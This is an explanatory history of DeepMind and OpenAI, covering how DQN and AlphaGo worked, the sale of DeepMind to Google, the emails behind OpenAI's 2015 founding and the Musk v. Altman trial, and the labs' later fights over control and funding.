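Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) described the system, a deep Q-network (DQN), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its input was the last four images from the screen, each reduced to 84 × 84 gray pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. During training it also received the changes in the score. The researchers did not program in where the ball was or what the joystick did. A convolutional network, similar to AlexNet but much smaller, turned the pixels into one number for each of the 4 to 18 possible actions, depending on the game.

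Each of these numbers is an estimate of *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then playing as well as possible. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. DeepMind set it to 0.99 in the 2015 version, so a point 100 steps away counted about 37% as much as an immediate one.

After each action, the system observes the reward *r* and the new situation *s*′. Q-learning uses these to form a better estimate of what the action was worth, and then adjusts each weight *w* toward it:

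target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) among all actions a′)

new w = w + ε × (target − Q(s, a)) × ∂Q(s, a)/∂w

Suppose the network assigns an action a value of 2.0, the action earns 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has a value of 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5, or about 2.5, so the update raises the old estimate slightly. Over many repetitions, credit for a point spreads backward to the earlier actions that led to it. The system usually took the action with the highest value, but it also made some random moves because it might otherwise never have found a better one. All its moves were random at the start of training, and the share of random moves later fell to one in ten.

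Earlier combinations of Q-learning and neural networks had often been unstable. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and every change to the weights alters how the system plays, which changes the data it learns from next. DQN therefore used experience replay, storing its last million frames and training on random samples from them. The 2015 version also calculated its training targets with an older copy of the network, updated only periodically, so that the targets did not shift after every change to the weights.

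#### Scores against people

Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on seven games in 2013. The human scores are an expert player's medians after about two hours of playing each game, and the other scores are averages.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
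| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the expert at the first three games. The paper describes its result on Beam Rider as close to human performance, which overstates it. DQN did much worse at the last three, which require long-term strategies.

In 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, extended the test to 49 games and compared DQN with a professional games tester:

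relative score = 100 × (DQN − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

DQN reached more than 75% of the human score on 29 of the games, which is the standard that "human-level" in the paper's title refers to. It also outperformed the best earlier learning methods on 43 games. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the brick wall so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and destroyed the bricks from there. But it made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of moves before scoring any points.

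DQN also learned slowly, training on about 38 days' worth of play for each game, while the tester had practiced for about two hours. Later systems did better on the hard games, and *Learning to Play* (2026) describes one from 2020 that succeeded at 57 games.

### The sale to Google

By the time of the 2015 paper, Google owned DeepMind. Thiel had stopped investing in late 2012 because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream. LessWrong's *Book review* calls the second reason "bizarre" for 2012, but it is less strange given that Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding for Hinton's three-person company that December. Hassabis was not enthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending his time raising money.

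Facebook offered more than Google did. Hassabis turned Facebook down after talking with Mark Zuckerberg, who seemed to him to consider AI no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who had already invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Musk may have helped bring in Google, the winning bidder, by boasting about his investment to its co-founder Larry Page. Google could credibly promise enough computing power, while Musk might have struggled to raise the money without Thiel.

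Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. News reports at the time put the price between $400 million and about $650 million, and Fortune later put it at about $500 million. Even the lowest figure is nine times what Google had paid for Hinton's company. The founders wanted an ethics and safety board, and their talks with Google about DeepMind's independence went on for years.

Reviewers of Mallaby's book disagree about whether DeepMind had to sell. The Digitopoly reviewer finds it hard to imagine an alternative, because AGI research needs so much computing and few investors in London would pay for it. The LessWrong reviewer argues, in effect, that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. But those companies raised most of their money after deep learning had achieved much more than it had by 2014, so their success is weak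 evidence about what investors would have done then.

#### The hope for a single project

Hassabis also hoped that there would be only one serious attempt to build AGI. He imagined elite scientists in a secluded research center, working to create a safe superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people. The idea came partly from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and partly from *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel whose hero trains on a space station to save humanity.

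This plan is appealing because a team without rivals can take its time over safety, but it requires everyone else to trust the people in charge. Musk did not trust them, and after attending a meeting of DeepMind's safety board in 2015, he helped found a competitor.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so the number of possible sequences is roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, compared with about 10¹²³ for chess. Deep Blue had combined a very fast search with a hand-written formula for judging positions, but nobody had managed to write a good formula for Go, in which every stone is worth the same and strong players rely heavily on intuition.

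*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) explains how DeepMind's program AlphaGo reduced the amount of search it needed. Its policy network reduced the number of moves to consider, and its value network evaluated positions without playing them out to the end. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, co-wrote the paper.

The **policy network** takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. It has 13 layers and first learned to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. After this training, it predicted the expert's move correctly 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

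**Self-play** came next. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. With *z* equal to +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *p* for the probability that the network had given to move *a* in position *s*, the update after each game was:

new w = w + ε × z × ∂ log p(a | s)/∂w

This training makes the network more likely to repeat every move from a game it won and less likely to repeat every move from a game it lost. Many good moves in lost games therefore become less likely, but these errors tend to average out over enough games. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people.

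The **value network** predicts the winner from a board position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions generated by self-play, each from a different game, and both errors were about 0.23.

**Tree search** combined these parts during a game. For each move in its tree of possible continuations, AlphaGo stored the policy network's probability *P*, the number of visits *N*, and *Q*, the average result of those visits. It then repeated four steps many times:

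1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest value of Q + c × P ÷ (1 + N) at each turn, where *c* is a constant, until the path reaches the edge of the tree. The added term favors moves that look promising but have had few visits.
2. Add the new position to the tree and use the policy network to give its moves their probabilities.
3. Judge the position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of one quick game, which a much cruder policy plays out to the end.
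4. Update *Q* and *N* for every move along the path.

After searching, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. The search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger one from self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied set of good moves, while the stronger network had concentrated on a single best one.

### The match with Lee Sedol

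In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. From March 9 to 15, 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in Seoul and won four games to one, according to Fast Company Middle East.

The best-known moment of the match was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which surprised the commentators. Its engineers later found an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, quotes Lee as saying that the move changed his mind about the program and that "AlphaGo is creative." Lee won the fourth game with a famous move of his own, the 78th.

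Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought a victory over a professional was at least a decade away. The forecast was less mistaken than it sounds, because two of the three works they cite for it date from 2000 and 2002, when "at least a decade" would have been correct. The third is a magazine article from 2014, and anyone who still expected to wait ten years then was badly wrong.

### AlphaZero and the question of generality

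AlphaGo depended on records of human games and some hand-coded knowledge of Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started from random moves and learned only from self-play. A single network produced both move probabilities and a prediction of the winner. Tree search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner of each game. The improved network then made later searches stronger.

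Later the same year, AlphaZero applied this method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to Soha's *Từ "Nước đi 37" chấn động toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese version of an essay by Hassabis, AlphaZero mastered chess within hours, starting with only the rules, and beat Stockfish, the leading chess program.

Whether all this was progress toward general intelligence depends partly on whether we count the trained network or the learning algorithm as the system. DeepMind trained a separate network for each Atari game, so a network that had learned Breakout could not play Pong. AlphaZero likewise needed separate training for each board game. By Legg and Hutter's measure, each trained network was nearly as narrow as Deep Blue. But their measure also applies to agents that can keep learning, and DQN's learning algorithm, which started from scratch on each game and became competent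 at dozens, was far more general than any network it produced. The 2015 Atari paper cites Legg and Hutter when it describes a wide range of abilities as a central goal of general AI.

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, presented DQN as the first "general purpose learning agent" of its kind. They imagined that such technology might one day let a Google user ask an app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Planning a trip is very different from playing Breakout, because it requires language and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and no score on the screen measures the traveler's satisfaction. DeepMind's algorithms could learn many games because every game gave them a clear measure of success and unlimited practice, which most human work does not provide.

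DQN and AlphaZero were steps toward more general learning methods, but neither system came close to human-level breadth of ability or to OpenAI's economic test. They showed that one method could replace the expertise people had previously built in by hand for each game, as deep learning had done for images.

### Hassabis after ten years

In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) credits AlphaGo with heralding the modern era of AI. At Stanford he said only that it was "maybe" the start. AlexNet has at least as good a claim, and today's language models grew out of other work. Hassabis has better evidence of AlphaGo's importance in AlphaFold, a program for predicting the shapes of proteins that DeepMind began as soon as the team returned from Seoul. It predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins and brought him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold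 was a new system with its own training data, so DeepMind mainly carried over from Go an approach to problems with enormous numbers of possible answers.

A decade after the match, Lee told an audience in Seoul that AI had changed the core concepts of Go, according to The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026). He added that AI could be a partner for humanity, but that people had to be careful not to lose control of it.

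In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis said that AI was not yet close to AGI, because it lacked true creativity and made elementary mistakes alongside brilliant answers. He wanted to see a system invent a game as elegant as Go, which is much harder than finding a new strategy for playing it. He has since shortened his timetable. He had long said five to ten years, but in October he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI within two to three, according to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Enikos' *Google* (2026) had reported in August that he was moving to a new post as chief scientist, devoted entirely to AGI.

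## The argument for a rival laboratory: OpenAI's founding in 2015

Demis Hassabis wanted a single careful project to build AGI. The people who founded OpenAI in 2015 objected to a single project, at least if it belonged to Google. They set up a nonprofit laboratory to pursue AGI themselves, so that Google and DeepMind would not be the only ones to have it.

The founders' private reasoning became public because one of them, Elon Musk, later sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the court case and others that OpenAI published in 2024 to defend itself.

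### From an email to a launch

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Musk. He had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not." If so, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and hire many of the 50 or so best researchers. Hassabis had also drawn on the Manhattan Project, but his plan did not allow for a competitor. Under Altman's proposal, a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and if the project worked, the staff would earn what start-up employees earn. Musk answered two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation."

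Altman sent a fuller plan on June 24. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment," with safety as a "first-class requirement." Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View, California. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant in unclear cases: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in YC's start-ups, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

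In August, Musk attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, his rocket company. DeepMind's founders had wanted such a board when they sold the company to Google.

The talks between Altman and Musk turned to money in October. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an exchange in which Altman suggested that Musk commit $100 million. Altman also proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. Musk wanted to settle the governance first because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

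By November the project's working name was YC AI, which Musk disliked because it sounded like a subsidiary. He proposed "Freemind," to suggest digital intelligence that everyone could use freely. Greg Brockman, who was organizing recruitment, sent offers with a salary of $175,000 and a small share in YC's start-ups.

The founders planned to announce OpenAI on December 11. That morning Altman warned Musk that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" the next day and was "literally cornering people at NIPS," the conference where Google had bought Geoffrey Hinton's company three years before. Ilya Sutskever, who had joined Google through that purchase, promised around noon to join OpenAI, and the announcement went out at 1:30 p.m.

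The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 and asked each of them to personally promise to ignore all counteroffers. The new salaries were still low for the field. Facebook had verbally offered one of the founders, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year.

Musk wrote to congratulate the team on the afternoon of the launch. He said their rivals had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin," but that he liked the odds. One recipient was Andrej Karpathy, who had written a gloomy blog post in 2012 for people who thought AI was anywhere close.

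### The founders' four premises

Nobody at OpenAI set out the case for it as a formal argument. The emails do contain one, though, and it needs four premises:

1. People cannot stop the development of AI.
2. Whoever controls AGI first will gain great power.
3. Google and DeepMind are likely to be first, and they should not hold AGI alone.
4. A rival laboratory lowers the danger by more than it speeds up development.

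#### Can anyone stop AI?

Altman gave no evidence for his "almost definitely not," but some existed. Several of the world's richest companies, including one in China, were bidding for researchers. The main methods were in published papers. AlexNet had run on two graphics cards made for gamers, whose sale no government could easily police.

Still, people may be able to slow something they cannot stop. Altman apparently thought so too, since he was also planning a public letter about regulation, though in June he proposed holding it back until the laboratory was under way. His estimate that only about 50 people mattered also weakens his argument. If one new organization could hire many of them, somebody could have tried to get the same people to agree on a slower pace. Such an agreement would probably not have lasted, because universities kept training new researchers. Altman's premise is therefore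 more convincing over several decades than over the few years that concerned Musk.

#### How much power would AGI give?

Musk wanted the new laboratory to be the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach." In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. His co-founders Sutskever and Brockman shared the fear. During a 2017 dispute over who would control OpenAI, they wrote in an email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, that its goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship."

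The idea is that a machine as capable as people at most intellectual work could also do AI research. It could help design a better machine, which could design a better one still. If each step took days or weeks, a laboratory that began a few months ahead might soon be impossible to catch. Such a rapid jump to far beyond human ability is usually called a hard takeoff.

In 2015 this argument was purely theoretical, and recent experience suggested the opposite. Most of AlexNet's competitors had adopted its approach within a year. If AGI arrived gradually, its first owner might have a very good product and several competitors close behind.

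The speed of takeoff also matters for the founders' remedy, which was to spread AI widely. In answers he drafted for a Wired fact-checker in March 2016, Brockman wrote that many agents with similar capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check." This works if takeoff is slow enough for their capabilities to stay similar, but then being first matters much less. In a hard takeoff, being first matters enormously, but the leader may get too far ahead for the others to check it. The founders could still say they would rather a nonprofit won than Google, but that is an argument for trusting OpenAI with the power, not for distributing it.

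#### Was Google likely to win?

Google had the strongest position in the field in 2015. It owned DeepMind, which had recently succeeded with Atari games, and it also had Google Brain and employed Hinton half-time. In February 2016, Musk guessed that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would likely pass 10% within two or three years.

Sutskever was more cautious. He replied that nobody could yet build AI because "we lack key ideas," and that such ideas came more from top people than from large clusters of computers. If he was right, Google's money gave it less of an advantage than Musk feared. That gave a small laboratory a real chance, but it also weakened the argument that Google would win without OpenAI.

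Whether to trust Google was a separate question, and for Musk it was personal. He testified at the 2026 trial that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "speciesist" for worrying that AI might wipe out humanity (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Altman gave no reason in his first email for preferring someone other than Google.

DeepMind could have answered that its founders took the dangers seriously and had sought outside oversight, and that Musk had just attended a meeting of the board meant to provide it. It could also have asked why anyone should trust the alternative, since Altman's June plan left the hardest decisions to himself and four billionaires. OpenAI's founders soon saw this problem in their own organization, and the 2017 email about dictatorship warned Musk that he might end up with absolute control.

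#### Would a rival make AGI safer?

The whole plan depended on the premise that a new laboratory would not make AGI arrive much sooner, but the founders wrote least about this premise. Altman's phrase "going to happen anyway" suggests they might have argued that Google would reach AGI at about the same date with or without a competitor, so any improvement in who controls AGI would be worth having. Brockman also hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and persuade researchers to think about humanity winning, whichever company they worked for.

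However, a competitor also changes what the leader does, because a laboratory with a rival close behind may lose its lead if it stops to check whether its system is safe. Signs of this rivalry appeared before OpenAI had opened, when DeepMind prepared its counteroffers. Two months later Musk was asking for a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. He told Brockman that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind."

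OpenAI gave DeepMind a well-funded rival with the same declared goal. Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft were already competing with Google, as the founders might have pointed out, but those companies mainly wanted better products. Nobody in the correspondence tried to estimate how much sooner AGI might come because of OpenAI, or how much safer it would be. In 2015 the fourth premise was more a hope than a conclusion, and people still disagree about how the gamble turned out.

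### The $1 billion pledge

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. On November 22, 2015, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and suggested announcing a commitment of $1 billion. "This is real," he added. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The number was partly a recruiting tool. Musk wrote in December that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent."

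The nonprofit received far less than had been pledged. In a March post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) put its donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If both amounts were close to those limits, the total was around $135 million, roughly a seventh of the pledge.

The sources differ on how much Musk donated. In a March 2023 social media post included in Field's list, he said he had given about $100 million. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the amount at $38 million during the trial, which is also the usual figure in the press. That is consistent with OpenAI's earlier figure of "less than $45M," while Musk's figure exceeds both.

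Taken literally, Musk's promise to cover the rest would have cost him about $910 million, and the $38 million he gave was about 4% of that. But he made the promise in an informal email about a press announcement and set no date for payment. He also stopped his regular donations of $5 million a quarter in 2017, during the dispute over control, and left the board the next year. OpenAI's lawyers nevertheless argued at the trial that he had never kept his promise, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

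### Did the SpaceX meeting lead to OpenAI?

Planning for OpenAI began before the August meeting that Musk hosted, although Sebastian Mallaby, in his 2026 history of DeepMind, says that Musk used what he learned there to found the laboratory. Altman had proposed the laboratory in May and had already named Google as the competitor to beat. Musk had agreed to a detailed plan on June 24, at least five weeks before the meeting.

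The emails are strong evidence about this sequence because they were written at the time. They don't show what Musk heard in August or what he did with it, and neither the archive nor Field's list includes any exchange between Musk and Altman from July through September. Musk did become more involved afterward. In June he had only agreed to a plan, but in November he offered data from Tesla's cars and as much of his time as would be useful, and wrote that he "can't be lukewarm about this." The meeting may have helped change his mind, as Mallaby's account would suggest, or Altman's persistence may have been enough.

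A history of DeepMind can show how the August meeting looked to people there, who learned of the new laboratory only later and had reason to feel used. Musk's testimony about Page is evidence of his motive, or at least of the motive he wanted a jury to hear, but it cannot explain why Altman wrote to him. Most likely, Altman supplied the plan, Musk already distrusted Google, and the meeting at most strengthened Musk's resolve.

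### What "open" meant

From the start, the founders privately planned to make exceptions to open publication. Altman's June plan left open which work to publish, and in November he intended to have the bylaws require board approval for the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. After the launch, he and Musk gave interviews praising open-source AI, meaning AI whose code anyone may use and change. Listeners could easily have concluded that OpenAI would publish everything.

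On January 2, 2016, Musk forwarded a complaint about those interviews to his co-founders. The sender, whose name is redacted in the court documents, argued that openness could make AI more dangerous and linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever summarized the essay as arguing that if a hard takeoff is possible and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then OpenAI, by publishing everything, could enable an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

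Sutskever largely accepted this and answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science." He added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes." Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

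OpenAI quoted this exchange in its March 2024 post to show that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. The quotation in the main text ends with an ellipsis just before Sutskever's remark about recruitment. That remark doesn't alter his point about the distant future, but it suggests that he valued openness in 2016 at least partly because it attracted researchers, who may have taken it for a principle.

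The founders disclosed some of their reservations. When Wired's fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted an answer saying that this seemed best in the short term but might not be later, for example with a dangerous technology. Musk approved the answer with a "Yup." OpenAI therefore has a good case that its founders, including Musk, never promised to publish everything forever. Musk's one-word reply is weaker evidence that he would have accepted any particular degree of secrecy. In 2020, when Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open."

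Competition later gave OpenAI another reason for secrecy. In January 2018, Karpathy, who had moved to Tesla, warned that a laboratory that couldn't afford to compete with Google might be "helping them out 'for free'" by publishing, since Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale.

Sutskever's definition is also hard to reconcile with the fear that led to OpenAI's founding. An organization can share the benefits of AGI while keeping the science, and with it the power, to itself. Google could have promised the same. Under this definition, the two laboratories differed mainly in that OpenAI was legally a nonprofit, "not organized for the private gain of any person," according to its articles of incorporation.

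### The trial and its documents

Musk first sued in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity by adding a profit-making business to it, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted more than $130 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit arm and both men removed from their posts. The trial began in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026.

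*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes. These included texts in which Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together, as well as Brockman's diaries. Much of what is now known about the founding comes from this material.

The wording of the emails is probably reliable, since people on both sides had copies and could have challenged a false one, but the selection is less reliable. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a December 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) argued that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the beginning. It quoted a November 2015 email in which he preferred an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. But Field describes another email from the same month in which Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3," the American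 tax category for charities. A reader who saw only one of these emails would think his views were more settled than they were.

Other parts of the record are missing because lawyers redacted passages and the founders settled many matters by telephone. The emails were also meant to persuade. In May 2015 Altman was writing to Musk, who was very rich and had once tried to buy DeepMind to keep it out of the wrong hands. An appeal to fear of Google was therefore well chosen, whether or not that fear was Altman's main reason for proposing a new lab.

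On May 18, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains that the deadlines barred Musk from suing over harm that occurred before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. The Decoder (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing.

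The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk's lawyers said that it had. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, the defense answered that no evidence showed any conditions on his donations or any commitment to remain a nonprofit.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. A party usually can't appeal until the whole case is over, and this one continues because Musk and his AI company xAI also accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition. On May 19 his lawyers asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reports that, as of August 10, the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. A mediator she appointed in July was trying to settle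 the entire dispute. xAI has an appeal against OpenAI before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in a different lawsuit about trade secrets.

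## Control and money at DeepMind and OpenAI, 2016 to 2022

DeepMind and OpenAI both said they wanted AGI to benefit everyone, but neither could pay for the research alone. Anyone who put in hundreds of millions of dollars would want a say in the result. DeepMind had sold itself to Google in 2014 and then tried to win back some independence. OpenAI started out independent and had to decide how much control to give up for money.

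### Project Mario

The 2015 meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX did not settle who would control AGI. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, excerpted in the magazine Colossus in 2026, describes the founders' later talks with Google and its parent company, Alphabet, under the name Project Mario.

DeepMind's founders wanted a board of nine, with three DeepMind insiders, three people from Alphabet and three independents. Neither side would have had a majority, so the independents would have decided any dispute between them. Alphabet would have been paying for the laboratory, but the other six board members could have outvoted its three.

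The founders also planned to leave Google and wanted $5 billion to do it. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, offered $1 billion. Kahn (2020), in *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I*, puts DeepMind's administrative expenses for 2018, including staff and computing, at $746 million. At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about 16 months and the full $5 billion less than seven years, and costs were rising.

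Leaving would also have meant giving up access to Google's computers. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo. This was a competitor's guess, but it gives a rough idea of how much computing power an independent DeepMind would have had to replace.

In 2018 the two sides reached a term sheet, an outline of a deal that normally comes before a binding contract. Google had little reason to sign, since it already owned DeepMind, and the founders' main leverage was the threat to resign. AlphaGo had also made DeepMind more valuable to Google. One AI executive told Kahn that buying it was "the best marketing spend Google ever made." The deal collapsed, and DeepMind remained an ordinary subsidiary.

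### The quarrel over a for-profit OpenAI

By mid-2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations would not be enough. Sutskever had ranked large computer clusters below good ideas in 2016, but clusters had since become more important. Researchers had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of GPUs, so a laboratory with more machines could run experiments that others could not.

In an email on July 12, 2017, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He also wrote that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware." That upper limit was more than 70 times the roughly $135 million the nonprofit received in donations. His forecasts in the email were poor, including one that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, but he was right that spending would have to grow enormously.

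Musk agreed that the structure might have to change. According to Greg Brockman's notes on a meeting that July, Musk said a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. On August 11 an OpenAI program beat leading professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. The founders then spent six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

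Musk wanted to be the company's chief executive. A go-between, Shivon Zilis, reported that he was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of it. He would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Sam Altman would hold three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company," but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to perhaps 16 members, which would leave him with a quarter of the votes.

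OpenAI later said that Musk demanded "absolute control," but left out his promise to give it up. His rules still gave the others good reason to worry, because adding a director would require the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Musk's four appointees could have blocked every new director and kept their majority indefinitely.

On September 20, Sutskever emailed Musk about this worry on behalf of himself and Brockman. He used the phrase "AGI dictatorship" and also responded to Musk's argument that the others could always leave. Sutskever wrote that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would be much more important than any individual, so a resignation would not stop it.

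Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. They did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control because they were thinking about how much money they might make within two or three years.

Musk replied nine minutes later. "Discussions are over," he wrote, and he said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

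Musk next proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, which by OpenAI's account would have given it a $1 billion budget right away. It would also have put OpenAI in much the same position as DeepMind. Sutskever had objected in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission, and the staff did not want to work at Tesla.

Musk left the board in February 2018. Kahn reports that Musk cited the demands of running Tesla and SpaceX, and Tesla's growing competition with OpenAI for researchers. That December he told the others that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." The change in resources came within seven months, so his prediction was never tested.

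### The charter's promise to help a rival

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race." Later that year OpenAI made this a public commitment in its charter, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

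The promise was meant to address the main danger of founding a rival laboratory. If one of two close competitors stops competing and starts helping, the other can take its time over safety.

But the promise had several weaknesses. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and its founders had started it because they did not trust the most likely rival. There is no agreed way to calculate the chance of building AGI within two years, and the leading laboratory might not want help. The clause applied only if OpenAI was behind, so it never obliged OpenAI to slow down while in the lead. Until the clause was triggered, the charter gave OpenAI a reason to go faster, because it also stated that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over AGI's effects.

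Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, points out that the promise is missing from OpenAI's newer principles, which Altman (2026) published in April as *Our principles*. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the promise in one respect, since no rival has to be ahead, but it is an expectation rather than a commitment.

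OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, but it has not stopped competing with any other project in order to help it build AGI. Demis Hassabis's latest forecast for AGI is not far from the charter's example of when OpenAI would do so.

### The hundredfold cap

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which would raise money from investors under the control of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment:

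investor receives = the smaller of (uncapped return) and (100 × investment)

nonprofit receives = uncapped return − what the investor receives

TechCrunch illustrated the cap with an investment of $10 million, for which the limit is $1 billion. The possible outcomes look like this:

| Uncapped return on $10 million | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
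| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion |

An investment would have to grow by about 58% a year to reach the cap in ten years. The University of Michigan invested $20 million in OpenAI in the early years. Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot* describes court documents that list a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion for the stake, 100 times the original investment.

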